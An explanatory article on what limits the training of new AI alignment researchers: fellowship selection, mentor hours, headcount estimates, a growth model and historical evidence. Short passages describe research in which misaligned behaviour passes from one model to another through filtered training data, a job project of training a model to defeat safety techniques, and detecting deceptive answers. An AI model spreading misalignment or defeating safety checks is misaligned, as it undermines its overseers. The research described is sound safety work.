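# Bottlenecks in training new alignment researchers: mentor time, location and the years needed to build a record

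## How people become alignment researchers

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. They usually work at AI companies, non-profit institutes, government bodies or universities. Most sources count technical AI safety researchers, a wider group that also includes people who test AI systems for dangerous abilities, protect them against misuse or study their inner workings. Most counts put this wider group in the hundreds, and far more people apply to join than get in. Training programmes for newcomers have multiplied since about 2018, and the people who run and fund them disagree about what keeps the field from growing faster.

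### What the work consists of

Alignment, in the narrow sense used here, concerns what an AI system is trying to do. A system that ran a huge phishing campaign because a scammer told it to would count as aligned with the scammer, an example from Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself*. Companies still struggle to build models that reliably do as they are told.

Most of the research is experimental. Researchers take an existing language model, train or prompt it in a controlled way, and measure what changes. In one common design, called "model organisms" after the term in biology, they create a small artificial case of misalignment in a real model. They can then see how hard the misalignment is to produce and which remedies work, as Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains.

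A project by trainees at the AI company Anthropic is a fair example of the work. They took a language model with a preference for owls, the "teacher", and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained another model, the "student", on those sequences. The student developed the same preference, although the numbers had no visible connection with birds. Misaligned behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the trainees rigorously filtered the data. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same base model. Companies often train new models on text generated by older ones, so a fault could spread through data that looks harmless.

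In a working week, a researcher on a project like this writes code to generate and filter the numbers, starts training runs and waits for them, and asks the student model the same questions many times. The answers mean little without a comparison, so the researcher also needs a second student whose teacher had no favourite animal. Runs fail, often for dull reasons. The researcher also meets with collaborators, reads a good deal, and keeps a running document of results that may later become a paper.

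Alignment research requires programming and a practical knowledge of machine learning, but current models can write the code for some experiments if a person describes the task and supervises. The researcher then spends more effort deciding what to run and checking that the result is real. In the owl project, for example, some trace of owls might have slipped past the filter, and swapping the base model is a clever way to test for this. If the numbers carried a hidden meaning, any student model could pick it up, so an effect that appears only when teacher and student share a base model suggests that the cause lies in their shared internals. Researchers call the skill of choosing questions worth asking and seeing early which approaches will fail "research taste". A course can teach someone to run a training job, but taste seems to come mostly from working alongside people who have it, which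 is a large part of the case for mentors.

Employers ask for much the same mixture. According to *Companies Looking for "AI Safety" Staff* (October 2026), a report in the South Korean daily Segye Ilbo, OpenAI wanted alignment researchers to design experiments on whether models follow human intentions, and to develop ways for people to understand and oversee a model's decisions. A sample project in Anthropic's advert was to train a model to defeat safety techniques, then test how well the existing defences hold up. The salary range was $350,000 to $500,000.

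### The usual route in

No licence or degree guarantees entry to alignment research, so at each stage people have to produce evidence of their ability for whoever selects candidates for the next.

People usually begin with self-study or a course. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey meant to recruit mathematicians, recommends that newcomers use the ARENA curriculum for engineering and the month-long Iliad Intensive for theory. Someone who has worked through such material can show that they know how to build and analyze a small model, and that they cared enough to spend weeks on it.

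The next step is a small first project, such as a replication of a published result, an entry in a weekend research competition, or a few months in a part-time programme. It starts the newcomer's research portfolio, the papers, code, write-ups and references that others use to judge what a researcher can do. People who read fellowship applications treat a modest finished project as evidence that the applicant can choose a question of manageable size and finish the work.

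Most people in the field would recognise a mentored fellowship as the way in. A fellowship is a funded programme, usually lasting three to six months and sometimes less, in which a trainee does a research project under a mentor. The mentor is an established researcher who guides the project, usually part-time and for a fixed term. MATS, which began in 2021 as the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme, is among the best known. For its autumn 2026 cohort, MATS (2026) offered ten weeks with a stipend of $5,000 a month, a further $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. Its mentors were from organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the non-profit Redwood Research.

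*2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) puts the time spent on one MATS application at 22 hours: four on the general form, thirteen on applications to particular mentors, two on a coding test and three on a trial task. MATS also asked for two references. Candidates apply to mentors as well as to the programme, so much of the effort goes into finding the right mentor. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, describes applying as mainly reading one mentor's page after another.

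A completed fellowship shows an employer that a candidate is familiar with the field, has useful context and shares the organisation's aims, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026), a review of three years of writing on the field's hiring. The mentor's reference probably counts for at least as much, since the mentor often works at the kind of place where the fellow hopes to be hired.

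Ten weeks is little time to produce a paper, and some fellows go on to an extension or another fellowship. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* (2026) lists one fellow who arrived with a doctorate in alignment and two earlier fellowships, at LASR Labs and MATS. Applicants at this stage already have a record of working under guidance but still lack evidence that they can work independently.

People who complete the route get a job, a PhD place or a grant. Żurek cites John Teichman of MATS, who interviewed hiring managers and concluded that organisations select for people who can contribute without much supervision. A prospective doctoral supervisor has more reason to look at publications and at whether the applicant's questions could sustain several years of research. A grantmaker has to judge from a proposal and a portfolio whether the applicant will make progress alone.

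People skip stages, and some do them out of order. Levine recommends MATS for a first research project, but many of its entrants have already done one elsewhere. Larkin (2026) notes in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* that several programmes cater specifically to career changers and that most require neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning. A rejection is also weak evidence about an applicant. Żurek points out that even the best assessment methods correlate only moderately with later job performance.

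### From apprenticeship to programmes

In the mid-2010s, newcomers had little to apply to. They learned by getting to know one of the few established researchers and working with them, or went to one of the occasional workshops. One commenter on a later count of the field guessed that at most 30 people were doing research on existential risk from AI in 2015, few enough that newcomers could still enter the field through personal acquaintance. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined 17 training programmes, the oldest of which, AI Safety Camp, dates from 2018. MATS followed in 2021 and has since grown from 15 scholars to 175 fellows, according to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. In 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year.

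The programmes now on offer fall into a few kinds:

- Courses and bootcamps, such as ARENA and those of BlueDot Impact, teach a set curriculum.
- Part-time project programmes, such as SPAR and AI Safety Camp, put newcomers on a small project under a mentor or project lead, mostly online.
- Full-time mentored fellowships, such as MATS, LASR Labs, ERA and Astra, pay people to do research for some months.
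- Company fellowships bring outside researchers to a laboratory's own agenda or resources; Anthropic has one, and OpenAI began a pilot, the *Safety Fellowship*, in September 2026.
- Governance fellowships, such as those of GovAI, IAPS and Talos, prepare people for research or work on policy.
- Residencies take people who are already senior, as with Anthropic's paid placements of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders.

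### How many researchers there are

The most widely used estimate of the number of people in technical AI safety comes from one person. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated about 600 full-time equivalents, where one full-time equivalent is one person working full time or two working half time. His earlier post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), estimated about 300. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working directly on reducing existential risk from AI*, gave a separate estimate for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours of about 400 people, three quarters of them technical, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. The technical share of that estimate agrees with McAleese's 300, but the wide interval is more useful because it shows how uncertain the estimate is.

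McAleese listed every technical safety organisation he could find, 70 in all, and estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and published work. He called each final figure an "intuitive guess". His estimates for the active organisations add up to 604 people. The list is broader than alignment, since it includes companies that work on AI security and MATS itself, with 20 people.

The larger error is probably an undercount. McAleese counted 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and readers objected that these figures were too low. He replied that he had included only teams working full-time on safety, and that many other staff might contribute some of the time. Starting from a list of safety organisations also misses university researchers who do the same work under another name. One reader noticed that the new post had also raised the figures for past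 years, from under 50 people in 2016 to over 100, and inferred that the current total might be too low by 50 to 100%. McAleese answered that he had added organisations and simplified his model by assuming that each had its present staff from the day it opened. The doubling from 300 to 600 is therefore partly growth and partly better coverage.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable total for 2026, and a reliable one is among the things Żurek would most like to see. The closest count covers only OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The columnist Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to search public profiles and websites for safety staff at the four companies. Her column appeared in March 2026 as *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* at Bloomberg and as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to* in Mint. Glass.ai found 373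 people, 119 of them at Anthropic, out of more than 11,000 employees. McAleese's figure from about half a year earlier was 85 for the same companies without xAI. Hiring can hardly explain a gap of that size. Glass.ai used a broad definition that included people working on security or users' mental health, participants in bug-bounty programs, and fellows on temporary contracts. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the figures were too low, and declined to give their own.

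### Why the count of graduates does not match

Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish research programmes in 2026. For several reasons, it is misleading to compare this figure with the field's 600 researchers and conclude that the field trains three or four people for every one it employs.

The 600 measures full-time work at one moment, while the 2,500 is the number of people who pass through programmes in a year. Most of the 17 programmes that Thomas-Walters examined last less than six months, and some are part-time. If every one of Żurek's fellows worked full time for ten weeks, as at MATS, together they would do between 385 and 480 person-years of work.

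It is also unclear who counts as an alignment researcher. Żurek lists her estimate under technical positions, and separately guesses that governance fellowships produce graduates in the "mid-hundreds" each year. But she publishes no method for the larger figure, and she warns that "research" in her sources sometimes includes legal and policy work. The programmes also mix technical research with other work. MATS takes governance fellows, and in autumn 2026 it added tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to found organisations.

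Totals of programme graduates also count some people more than once. Someone who finishes two programmes in one year is counted twice but adds at most one person to the field. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, found 13 who had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA.

Fellowship graduates still outnumber new places. McAleese's data fit growth of 21% a year, which would add roughly 130 full-time equivalents to the base of 604 in 2026. Even if the true number were double that, and half of Żurek's fellows were repeat participants or headed for policy work, there would be about four graduates for each new place. Some graduates would fill vacated posts, but nobody has good figures for those.

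### Three suspected bottlenecks

One explanation for the bottleneck is a shortage of senior people to supervise. Supervision capacity is the number of juniors that a field's or an organisation's senior researchers can guide at once without the work getting worse, and on this view it limits how fast everything else can proceed. A second explanation is that capable graduates exist and supervisors could be found, but there are too few funded places, jobs and organisations to take them. A third is that the field has enough beginners but lacks experienced people who can run projects and teams from the day they arrive.

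Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, reported that applications to mentor at MATS were growing 2.2-fold a year and applications to be a fellow 1.8-fold, while the number of researchers at work grew only 1.25-fold. These figures seem to count against a shortage of mentors, but they don't settle the question, because people who apply to mentor may not be good mentors. Kidd also helps run MATS, was arguing for more founders, and described the post as hot takes.

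The three shortages can all exist at once, but they may not all bind. A shortage binds if easing it alone would produce more working researchers. Adding mentors will not help if their fellows cannot find jobs, nor will adding jobs if nobody can supervise the new hires.

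## The view that senior supervisors are the scarce resource

If a shortage of senior supervisors is what limits the field, more money and applicants will do little to help, because using either depends on the same few senior researchers. John Teichman made the fullest case for this view in a report for MATS Research, the organisation that runs the MATS fellowship. In the last quarter of 2025 he interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, non-profits, safety businesses, think tanks and government bodies. Most of the interviews covered technical safety work, and fewer covered governance.

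### Why organisations hire people they already know

Teichman argues that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality drops, even where there is money to hire more. If two senior researchers each mentor three juniors, a seventh junior who needs regular help takes time from the other six or from the seniors' own research. A team that grows too fast can therefore produce worse work despite having more people.

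Organisations short of senior supervisors look for people who need little guidance. They choose someone merely good who can start alone over someone who would be excellent after a year of close supervision. A bad hire wastes supervisors' attention as well as a salary, and a better hire could have used that attention. Teichman calls the result hyper-selectivity, which favours experienced researchers who can set their own agenda and contribute straight away.

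Independence is hard to judge from outside. A paper usually has several authors, and a reader can't tell which of them chose the question or noticed that the first experiment was broken, but somebody who worked beside the candidate for three months can. This explains Teichman's finding that direct experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, outweighs credentials, interviews and even publications. The endorsement has to come from a person whose standards the employer knows. Ordinary academic letters carry little weight because, according to a complaint quoted by MATS Research, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

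Ryan Kidd of MATS made a similar point when speaking to Haimes, the host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*. He said MATS alumni do well partly because of their own ability and partly because they leave with references from leading researchers. Those researchers often advise funders too, so a reference from one of them can help with a grant as well as a job.

All this works against capable people whom nobody in the field knows. Nobody will supervise them without a reference, which they can only earn by being supervised. A fellowship gets around this by letting an established researcher watch them work for a few months, but fellowship places also depend on mentors. In winter 2023–24 MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants, and individual mentors' rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. Its staff wrote that, because mentor time was scarce, they would rather risk turning away a strong participant than admit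 a weak one. Employers short of supervisors reason in much the same way.

Some mentors have found ways to judge people they don't know. For the same cohort, Neel Nanda, who works on interpreting the internals of models, took 30 people into a remote training phase of about a month. It ended with a research sprint in pairs, and he kept ten people, mainly based on their work in the sprint. An applicant he didn't know could earn a place by doing research in front of him. The other 20 spent a month on the training without getting a place, though many more people chose to follow it with no chance of one.

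Teichman's interviewees suggested several ways to get the same information with less effort. One was to have every mentor fill in a standard evaluation of research taste, speed, communication and independence at the end of a fellowship. Some organisations wanted four-week work trials, which would let them screen four to five times as many candidates but yield less research. Others wanted to watch people for longer, because a three-month project often doesn't show whether a researcher can work independently or does well only under close supervision. If they are right, fellowship references are least informative about independence, which is what short-staffed employers most need to know about.

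### How much weight the interviews can bear

Teichman presents his findings as a synthesis of impressions, not as measurements. He doesn't report how many of the 23 named supervision as their main obstacle, how many juniors a senior person can guide, or how quickly the work gets worse beyond that number. He spoke to people who hire and fund, but to nobody they had turned away. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field. The kinds of organisation he lists don't include universities, which supervise juniors for years at a time.

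MATS also has a stake in the answer. It supplies people who have been mentored and have references, and its report ends by inviting donations. The finding may still be right, since an organisation that places hundreds of fellows is well placed to hear why employers reject people, but the stake is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. There is less of that than there seems to be. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* agrees that senior mentors are in short supply, but relies largely on Teichman's interviews, adding only that research by BlueDot Impact agrees. Kidd, who told Haimes that mentorship is still "the main bottleneck", gave Teichman guidance on his report and commented on a draft of that review. He knows the field well, but his agreement with the other two is not independent evidence.

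One reader of the report asked whether anyone had checked how well its 2024 predecessor predicted the field's needs. MATS replied that nobody had done so explicitly, but that the earlier report's general categories of researcher seemed to have held up.

Two of Teichman's own findings do not fit the argument well. Some large, well-established organisations clearly had the capacity to take on more people, but internal headcount rules stopped them. Interviewees at technical organisations also said their strongest current demand was for what MATS Research calls iterators, researchers who quickly run experiments within someone else's agenda. If organisations mostly lacked people to direct the work, one would expect them to ask for those people first. This demand could still be consistent with the argument if employers want iterators who need very little help, and Teichman's interviewees did expect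 AI tools to shift demand towards judgement within a few years. But the report does not show how many of the vacancies require a senior person.

### What a mentor supplies, and in how many hours

A newcomer can't learn from a textbook whether a new research idea is worth three months of work. Suppose the newcomer wants to build a detector for deceptive answers. An experienced mentor may know that two groups tried the same method last year and found that their detectors were responding to the style of the test questions. Those groups may not have published, since failed projects seldom become papers. The mentor can also suggest a quick check that would expose the same fault in the first week, before the newcomer builds on the detector. When the project ends, the mentor can vouch for the newcomer, having seen how they responded to learning that their idea might not work.

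Fellows' comments to MATS in winter 2023–24 show that mentors' contributions varied widely. One fellow thought their research would have been far less valuable without the mentor's advice on which directions to take. Another had a mentor who knew the project only in outline, and managed with help from another participant and a staff member. A third, who worked remotely, had one meeting a week of 20 to 30 minutes towards the end and spent it mostly reporting progress. Mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme for 38% of fellows. Half of the others named their peers, so newcomers can evidently learn some of what they need from people who aren't senior.

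Supervision takes a modest amount of time. After its summer 2023 programme, MATS said mentors often had only one or two hours a week to discuss the technical side of the research with fellows. The following winter, fellows reported a median of 2.0 hours of communication a week with their mentor and a mean of 3.0, so a minority got much more than the rest. A team at New York University told applicants to expect an hour-long meeting each week for each project, an occasional individual meeting, detailed comments on drafts, and replies to messages within about 48 hours.

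The median fellow reports 20 hours of conversation with their mentor over ten weeks, or half a working week. Mentors spend more time than this, because they also choose among applicants and think about the project between meetings. Multiplying the 20 hours by the number of fellows can overstate a mentor's time in meetings, because when a mentor meets three fellows together, each of them reports the same hour.

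MATS also asked mentors what they would have given up to take one more fellow. 95% said progress on their own projects, while only 20% said time with their other fellows. Most mentors that winter received fewer fellows than they wanted because MATS was short of money, even though its staff called mentor time the limiting constraint.

These answers concern a part-time commitment of ten weeks. An employer who hires a junior researcher may be committing a senior one to supervising for years. The limit on supervision could therefore be much tighter in jobs than in fellowships, but no comparable survey of employers seems to exist.

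### A simple model of growth

Supervisors come from the ranks of former trainees, so a shortage of supervisors now limits how many there will be later. Suppose each supervisor trains *k* people at a time, training takes *T* years, and a share *p* of trainees become supervisors. Each supervisor produces *kp* new ones in *T* years and continues supervising, so the total is multiplied by 1 + *kp* every *T* years. The annual growth rate is (1 + *kp*)^(1/*T*) − 1.

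If *k* = 3, *p* = 0.3 and *T* = 4, a hundred supervisors train 300 people, 90 of whom become supervisors. After four years there are 190 supervisors, which is growth of about 17% a year. Three trainees per supervisor roughly matches the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, which had 63 fellows and just over 20 mentors. The values of *p* and *T* are only illustrations. *T* has to cover the whole time from beginner to competent supervisor, which is much longer than a fellowship.

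| Trainees per supervisor (*k*) | Share who become supervisors (*p*) | Years of training (*T*) | Supervisors after four years, from 100 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 4 | 190 | 17% |
| 6 | 0.3 | 4 | 280 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 2 | 361 | 38% |

Halving the training time produces more new supervisors than doubling the number of trainees. With six trainees each, the original hundred supervisors produce 180 new ones in four years. With three trainees each and training cut to two years, they produce the same 180 in two batches of 90, and the first batch trains another 81 supervisors during the second two years.

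In practice *k* and *T* both depend on the supervisor's hours. A supervisor with six hours a week can give two hours each to three trainees or one hour each to six. If trainees took longer to mature with half the attention, part of the gain from taking six would disappear, and all of it would disappear if training stretched from 4 years to about 6.4. The whole gain would also disappear if training still took 4 years but only 15% of trainees became supervisors. A programme that gives each trainee less of a mentor's time can therefore produce many more graduates without adding to the supply of people who can teach the next group.

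By the same numbers, a supervisor who meets a trainee for two hours a week, 50 weeks a year, spends 400 hours with them over four years. Only three trainees in ten go on to supervise, so existing supervisors spend about 1,300 hours in conversation with trainees for each new supervisor.

The model leaves out departures and recruits from other fields. If one supervisor in ten left every year, growth would fall from 17% to between 6% and 12%, depending on how many of the leavers' trainees could finish under someone else. A machine learning professor who turns to alignment may be able to supervise almost at once, without any of those 1,300 hours, and five such recruits a year for every hundred supervisors would raise growth to roughly 22%. Applications to mentor at MATS have risen far faster than they could if existing supervisors had to train every new one. The model also assumes that there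 are enough applicants, salaries and posts, which proponents of a rival view dispute.

The inputs are too uncertain to treat the 17% as a forecast. It happens to be close to the 21% a year that McAleese's counts of researchers suggest, but it would be 7% if *p* were 0.1.

### Evidence from German mathematics

The case so far assumes that good supervisors produce good researchers, but they may simply attract students who would have done well anywhere. The best students seek out the best professors, so the success of a famous professor's students proves little about the professor. The same doubt applies to Van Ours and Ridder's finding, cited by Waldinger, that economics doctoral students at three Dutch universities were less likely to drop out if their supervisors were more active researchers.

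*Quality Matters* (Waldinger 2010) gets around the problem by studying the Nazi expulsion of professors from German universities. In April 1933 the government passed a law to expel Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included most university professors. Within two years German universities had lost 41 of their 224 mathematics professors, or 18%. Those 41 accounted for 47% of the profession's publications when weighted by citations. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematicians and the University of Berlin five of 13, while the University of Munich lost none of its nine. Most of the expelled professors soon emigrated and could hardly go on supervising from abroad, and the universities took years to fill most of the empty posts.

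Waldinger used records of 690 students who completed doctorates in mathematics at 33 departments between 1923 and 1938. He measured a department's quality by the average citations to its professors' articles from 1925 to 1932. He then compared how students' results changed after 1933 in departments that had lost strong professors and in those that had not. This removes the influence of permanent differences between departments, such as the fame of Göttingen. The method assumes that the two groups would have developed alike without the expulsions, and Waldinger reports that they had been doing so before 1933. The effects below are for a rise of one standard deviation in a department's quality.

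| Outcome for the student | Average in the sample | Effect of a better department |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Later became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Received any citations over a lifetime | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, and some lasted for decades. They are also much better evidence than anything the AI safety field has produced about itself, because neither the students nor the professors chose what happened to them. They suggest that who teaches a young researcher matters a great deal, even among students able enough to do doctorates in one of the world's leading centres of mathematics.

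The study offers less support for the claim that each senior person can guide only a few juniors. According to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), Waldinger ruled out the explanation that students suffered merely because there were fewer professors per student. He advised policymakers to concentrate doctoral training in large programmes at a few excellent universities. That suggests a place in a crowded but excellent department may be worth more than a place in a quiet, mediocre one. However, the study isn't a clean test of crowding, because his ratio of students to professors counts everyone studying mathematics in the department, most of whom were going to be schoolteachers. It is therefore a poor measure of how many doctoral students each professor had.

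Several other differences limit what carries over to alignment. German students worked on a thesis for about three years, while a typical MATS cohort lasts ten weeks. Some of them lost a supervisor halfway, which is a different harm from never having had one. Waldinger measured whole departments, so the effect includes the influence of fellow students and the general level of conversation as well as the supervisor's. His figures also can't separate the effect of what professors taught from that of whom they knew. He remarks that recommendation letters of the time look strikingly like modern ones, and a professor exiled to Istanbul or New York was presumably a less useful referee for a chair in Germany. If references explain part of the effect on careers, the study fits Teichman's account of hiring quite well. But in that case, some of what a good supervisor gives is an advantage over other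 candidates, and giving that advantage to more people would not enlarge the field.

Waldinger's companion paper, *Peer Effects in Science*, used the same expulsions to study the professors who stayed, and found that the quality of their department made no difference to how much they produced. He attributes the contrast with the doctoral students to networks, because established scientists have contacts elsewhere while beginners depend on the people in their own department. This supports giving scarce senior attention to newcomers first, and suggests that their dependence fades as they gain colleagues of their own.

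Influential senior researchers can also hold a field back. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that after eminent life scientists died early, their collaborators published less in the field, but outsiders published markedly more, and the outsiders' papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Outsiders had seemed reluctant to challenge the field's leaders while those leaders were alive. A small field that admits people on the recommendations of a few mentors runs a similar risk, because the mentors' tastes shape which approaches get tried. Kidd told Haimes that he had worried about steering AI safety in the wrong direction when he was picking mentors largely from people whose work he had read. MATS now asks about 30 advisers to review mentor applications.

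## The view that places, jobs and funding are scarcer than mentors

MATS, a large fellowship, turns away many prospective mentors, which suggests that a shortage of supervisors is not what holds the field back. For its winter 2024–25 cohort, 87 prospective mentors applied, expecting to take 223 fellows between them. MATS planned for 80 fellows and took 77. By summer 2025 the number of prospective mentors had risen to 115, and MATS used about half of them, according to its *Summer 2025* page. In summer 2023, by contrast, a broad call for mentors had produced only about two people whom MATS did not take.

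In a comment under *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wrote that MATS accepted all mentor applicants in summer 2022 and 27% of applicants for winter 2026. His growth rates are less reliable, because one copy of the post gives the annual growth in mentor applications as 1.5-fold instead of 2.2-fold. The lower rate would be slower than the growth in fellow applications.

These figures suit the rival view, that places, jobs and funding are scarcer than mentors.

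### How MATS chooses its mentors

How much the surplus means depends on whether the people MATS rejected would have been good mentors. MATS staff are not experts in every kind of safety research, so they rely on what they call a "chain of trust", in which they pick advisers, the advisers help pick mentors, and the mentors pick fellows. For winter 2024–25 they listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30 and got 12, from research non-profits, AI companies, think tanks and grantmakers. The advisers scored mentor applicants from 1 to 10, mostly in their own areas, and suggested how many fellows each applicant should have. The median applicant had four reviews. MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged 7 or more, and took some who averaged between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research.

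MATS set those cut-offs partly to keep standards high and partly to arrive at 80 fellows. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that someone would have mentored badly, and a bigger programme would have set the cut-offs lower. MATS did not publish the distribution of scores, so outsiders can't tell how many people narrowly missed them. The subject of the research seems to have mattered too, since MATS accepted 11 of 18 applicants who worked on overseeing and controlling AI systems but only seven of 24 who studied models' internals. A gap that wide probably reflects the advisers' opinions about which research is useful as well as the candidates' ability to teach.

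One reader complained that statistics about anonymous advisers gave outsiders no means of checking the process. MATS later named ten of the twelve.

The surplus also shrank when MATS tried to use it, because some accepted mentors took fewer fellows than MATS offered them. MATS passed the spare places to other mentors and to people on its waiting list, but still finished three short of its target. The 223 was a sum of answers on a form, some of them evidently optimistic.

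### Fellows per mentor

MATS has grown mainly by adding mentors, from its *Summer 2022* cohort to the one described on its *Summer 2026* page as its largest to date.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | just over 20 | about 3 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
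| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The last row needs care because MATS does not count co-mentors consistently. In describing how many fellows each mentor had in winter 2024–25, it counted two people who shared fellows as one mentor. In summer 2026 it had a "megastream", in which researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere shared one application process and often supervised projects together. Each project had a primary mentor, and co-mentors came to meetings as needed. If three researchers guide two fellows on one project and all three count, the project has 0.67 fellows per mentor, though both fellows depend mainly on the same person. But differences in counting can hardly explain the whole decline. Even if half of the 100 mentors in 2026 were only co-mentors, the ratio without them would be 2.4, well below the 4.0 of summer 2023.

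The average number of fellows per mentor also understates how many fellows typically share a mentor. In winter 2024–25 the average was two, but the median fellow had a mentor with three fellows. The figures differ because a mentor with five fellows is counted once when averaging over mentors but five times when taking the median over fellows.

The decline suggests that MATS no longer has to assign each mentor as many fellows as they will accept. It could also mean that newer mentors are willing to take only one fellow. Some early mentors took many, including Neel Nanda, who had worked with about 60 fellows by 2026.

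### What applicants face

The most complete applicant figures come from *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), an unsigned web analysis of MATS's summer 2026 cohort. It appears to use MATS's own records. Its overview page, *MATS fellow selection* (2026), dated 10 May 2026, describes an analysis of application data and mentor evaluations from five cohorts, done to help design the next round. MATS's public page confirms the cohort's size but doesn't give the number of applicants, so most of the stage-by-stage figures are unconfirmed.

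| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Could apply to particular mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Had a work test or interview, or got further | 519 | 24% |
| Made at least one mentor's ranked list | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

The largest cut came before any mentor had read an application. A language model screened out people who clearly fell short, then scored the rest against written criteria. For experimental research, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%, and research experience far from the mentors' subjects earned less credit. This second stage removed 1,187 people. It saved mentors from having to read those applications, but it risks losing people whom a mentor would have liked.

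Other fellowships are at least as selective. Pivotal (2026), which runs a nine-week fellowship in London for about 25 people, typically accepts about 3% of applicants and says similar programmes accept 1 to 5%. A ten-person fellowship in Cape Town accepted about 1%, according to Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. Kidd reported that MATS accepted 33% of applicants for summer 2022 and 4.3% for summer 2025. The summer 2025 cohort had 98 fellows, which implies about 2,300 applicants, so the number applying for a summer place may not have grown between 2025 and 2026. Pivotal's post *Should I apply to a 3-5% acceptance rate fellowship?* includes a guess that acceptance rates across the field had stayed roughly constant for two years because programmes grew along with interest in them.

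More applicants find a place somewhere than low acceptance rates suggest, because many people apply to several programmes. If someone applies to seven and has an independent 3% chance at each, the chance of at least one offer is 1 − 0.97⁷, or about 19%. Real chances are not independent, because strong candidates get several offers while weak ones get none, however often they apply.

Applying widely takes time. Besides the 22 hours on MATS, yeedrag spent 17.5 hours on the Astra fellowship, nine on SPAR, and three to four on each of four others. The seven applications took about 61 hours in total, counting only once a coding test that MATS and Astra shared, and led to three offers. Programmes have been trying to shorten the process. MATS (2026) cut its first form for summer 2026 to one or two hours, and Pivotal's takes most people under an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. Even at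 an hour and a half each, 2,203 first-stage forms take about 3,300 hours in total, or 26 hours for every offer MATS made.

### The argument for more organisations

Fellowships last a few months, and people who complain of a shortage of places usually care more about what comes afterwards. Marius Hobbhahn made the early case in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023). He had recently founded Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and said that this biased him. He estimated that Apollo's first hiring round drew enough good applicants to staff a handful of new organisations. He also knew of capable people whom Anthropic, DeepMind and Redwood had rejected, and others who had finished MATS and could not find full-time work.

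Hobbhahn argued that existing organisations would not grow fast enough to take these people. In most industries, employers expect new hires to contribute little for the first few months and treat the cost as an investment. AI safety organisations could choose people who were useful from the first day, which was convenient for them but a bad sign for the field. Independent research on a grant was a poor substitute for a job, since few people with families or established careers would accept the risk. He thought little would be lost by trying new organisations, because most of their staff would otherwise do no safety work and could take their experience elsewhere if an organisation failed.

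He estimated that there were 2 to 20 times as many capable people as positions. The lower figure covers people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the higher one covers people who would need up to half a year and decent mentorship. He based these figures only on his own impressions. By his estimate, most of the surplus consists of people who need mentorship, which is scarce according to the supervisor account.

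MATS's 2026 admissions figures allow a rough check, though for fellowships rather than jobs. Mentors ranked 189 people and MATS made 126 offers, or 1.5 acceptable candidates per offer. Mentors may have stopped ranking once they had enough names, so the true ratio may be higher.

Hobbhahn accepted that mentorship was "a huge bottleneck" but thought that new organisations would ease it. He believed that many fairly junior people could already mentor, especially if they had managed people in other fields. Experienced researchers at large companies had interesting work and good colleagues, and little reason to teach beginners. Somebody at a new organisation would have to learn to supervise. The organisation could start by replicating or extending other people's research while its leaders learned to set their own research direction.

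He also wanted the field to grow much faster than it has, and suggested a tenfold increase every two years. He compared alignment with the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people. McAleese's counts fit growth of 21% a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about 12 years. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is loose, since nobody knows whether alignment can use so many people. But if the field needs to grow anywhere near as fast as he suggested, adding a few posts a year to existing teams won't be enough.

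### What stops organisations from forming and growing

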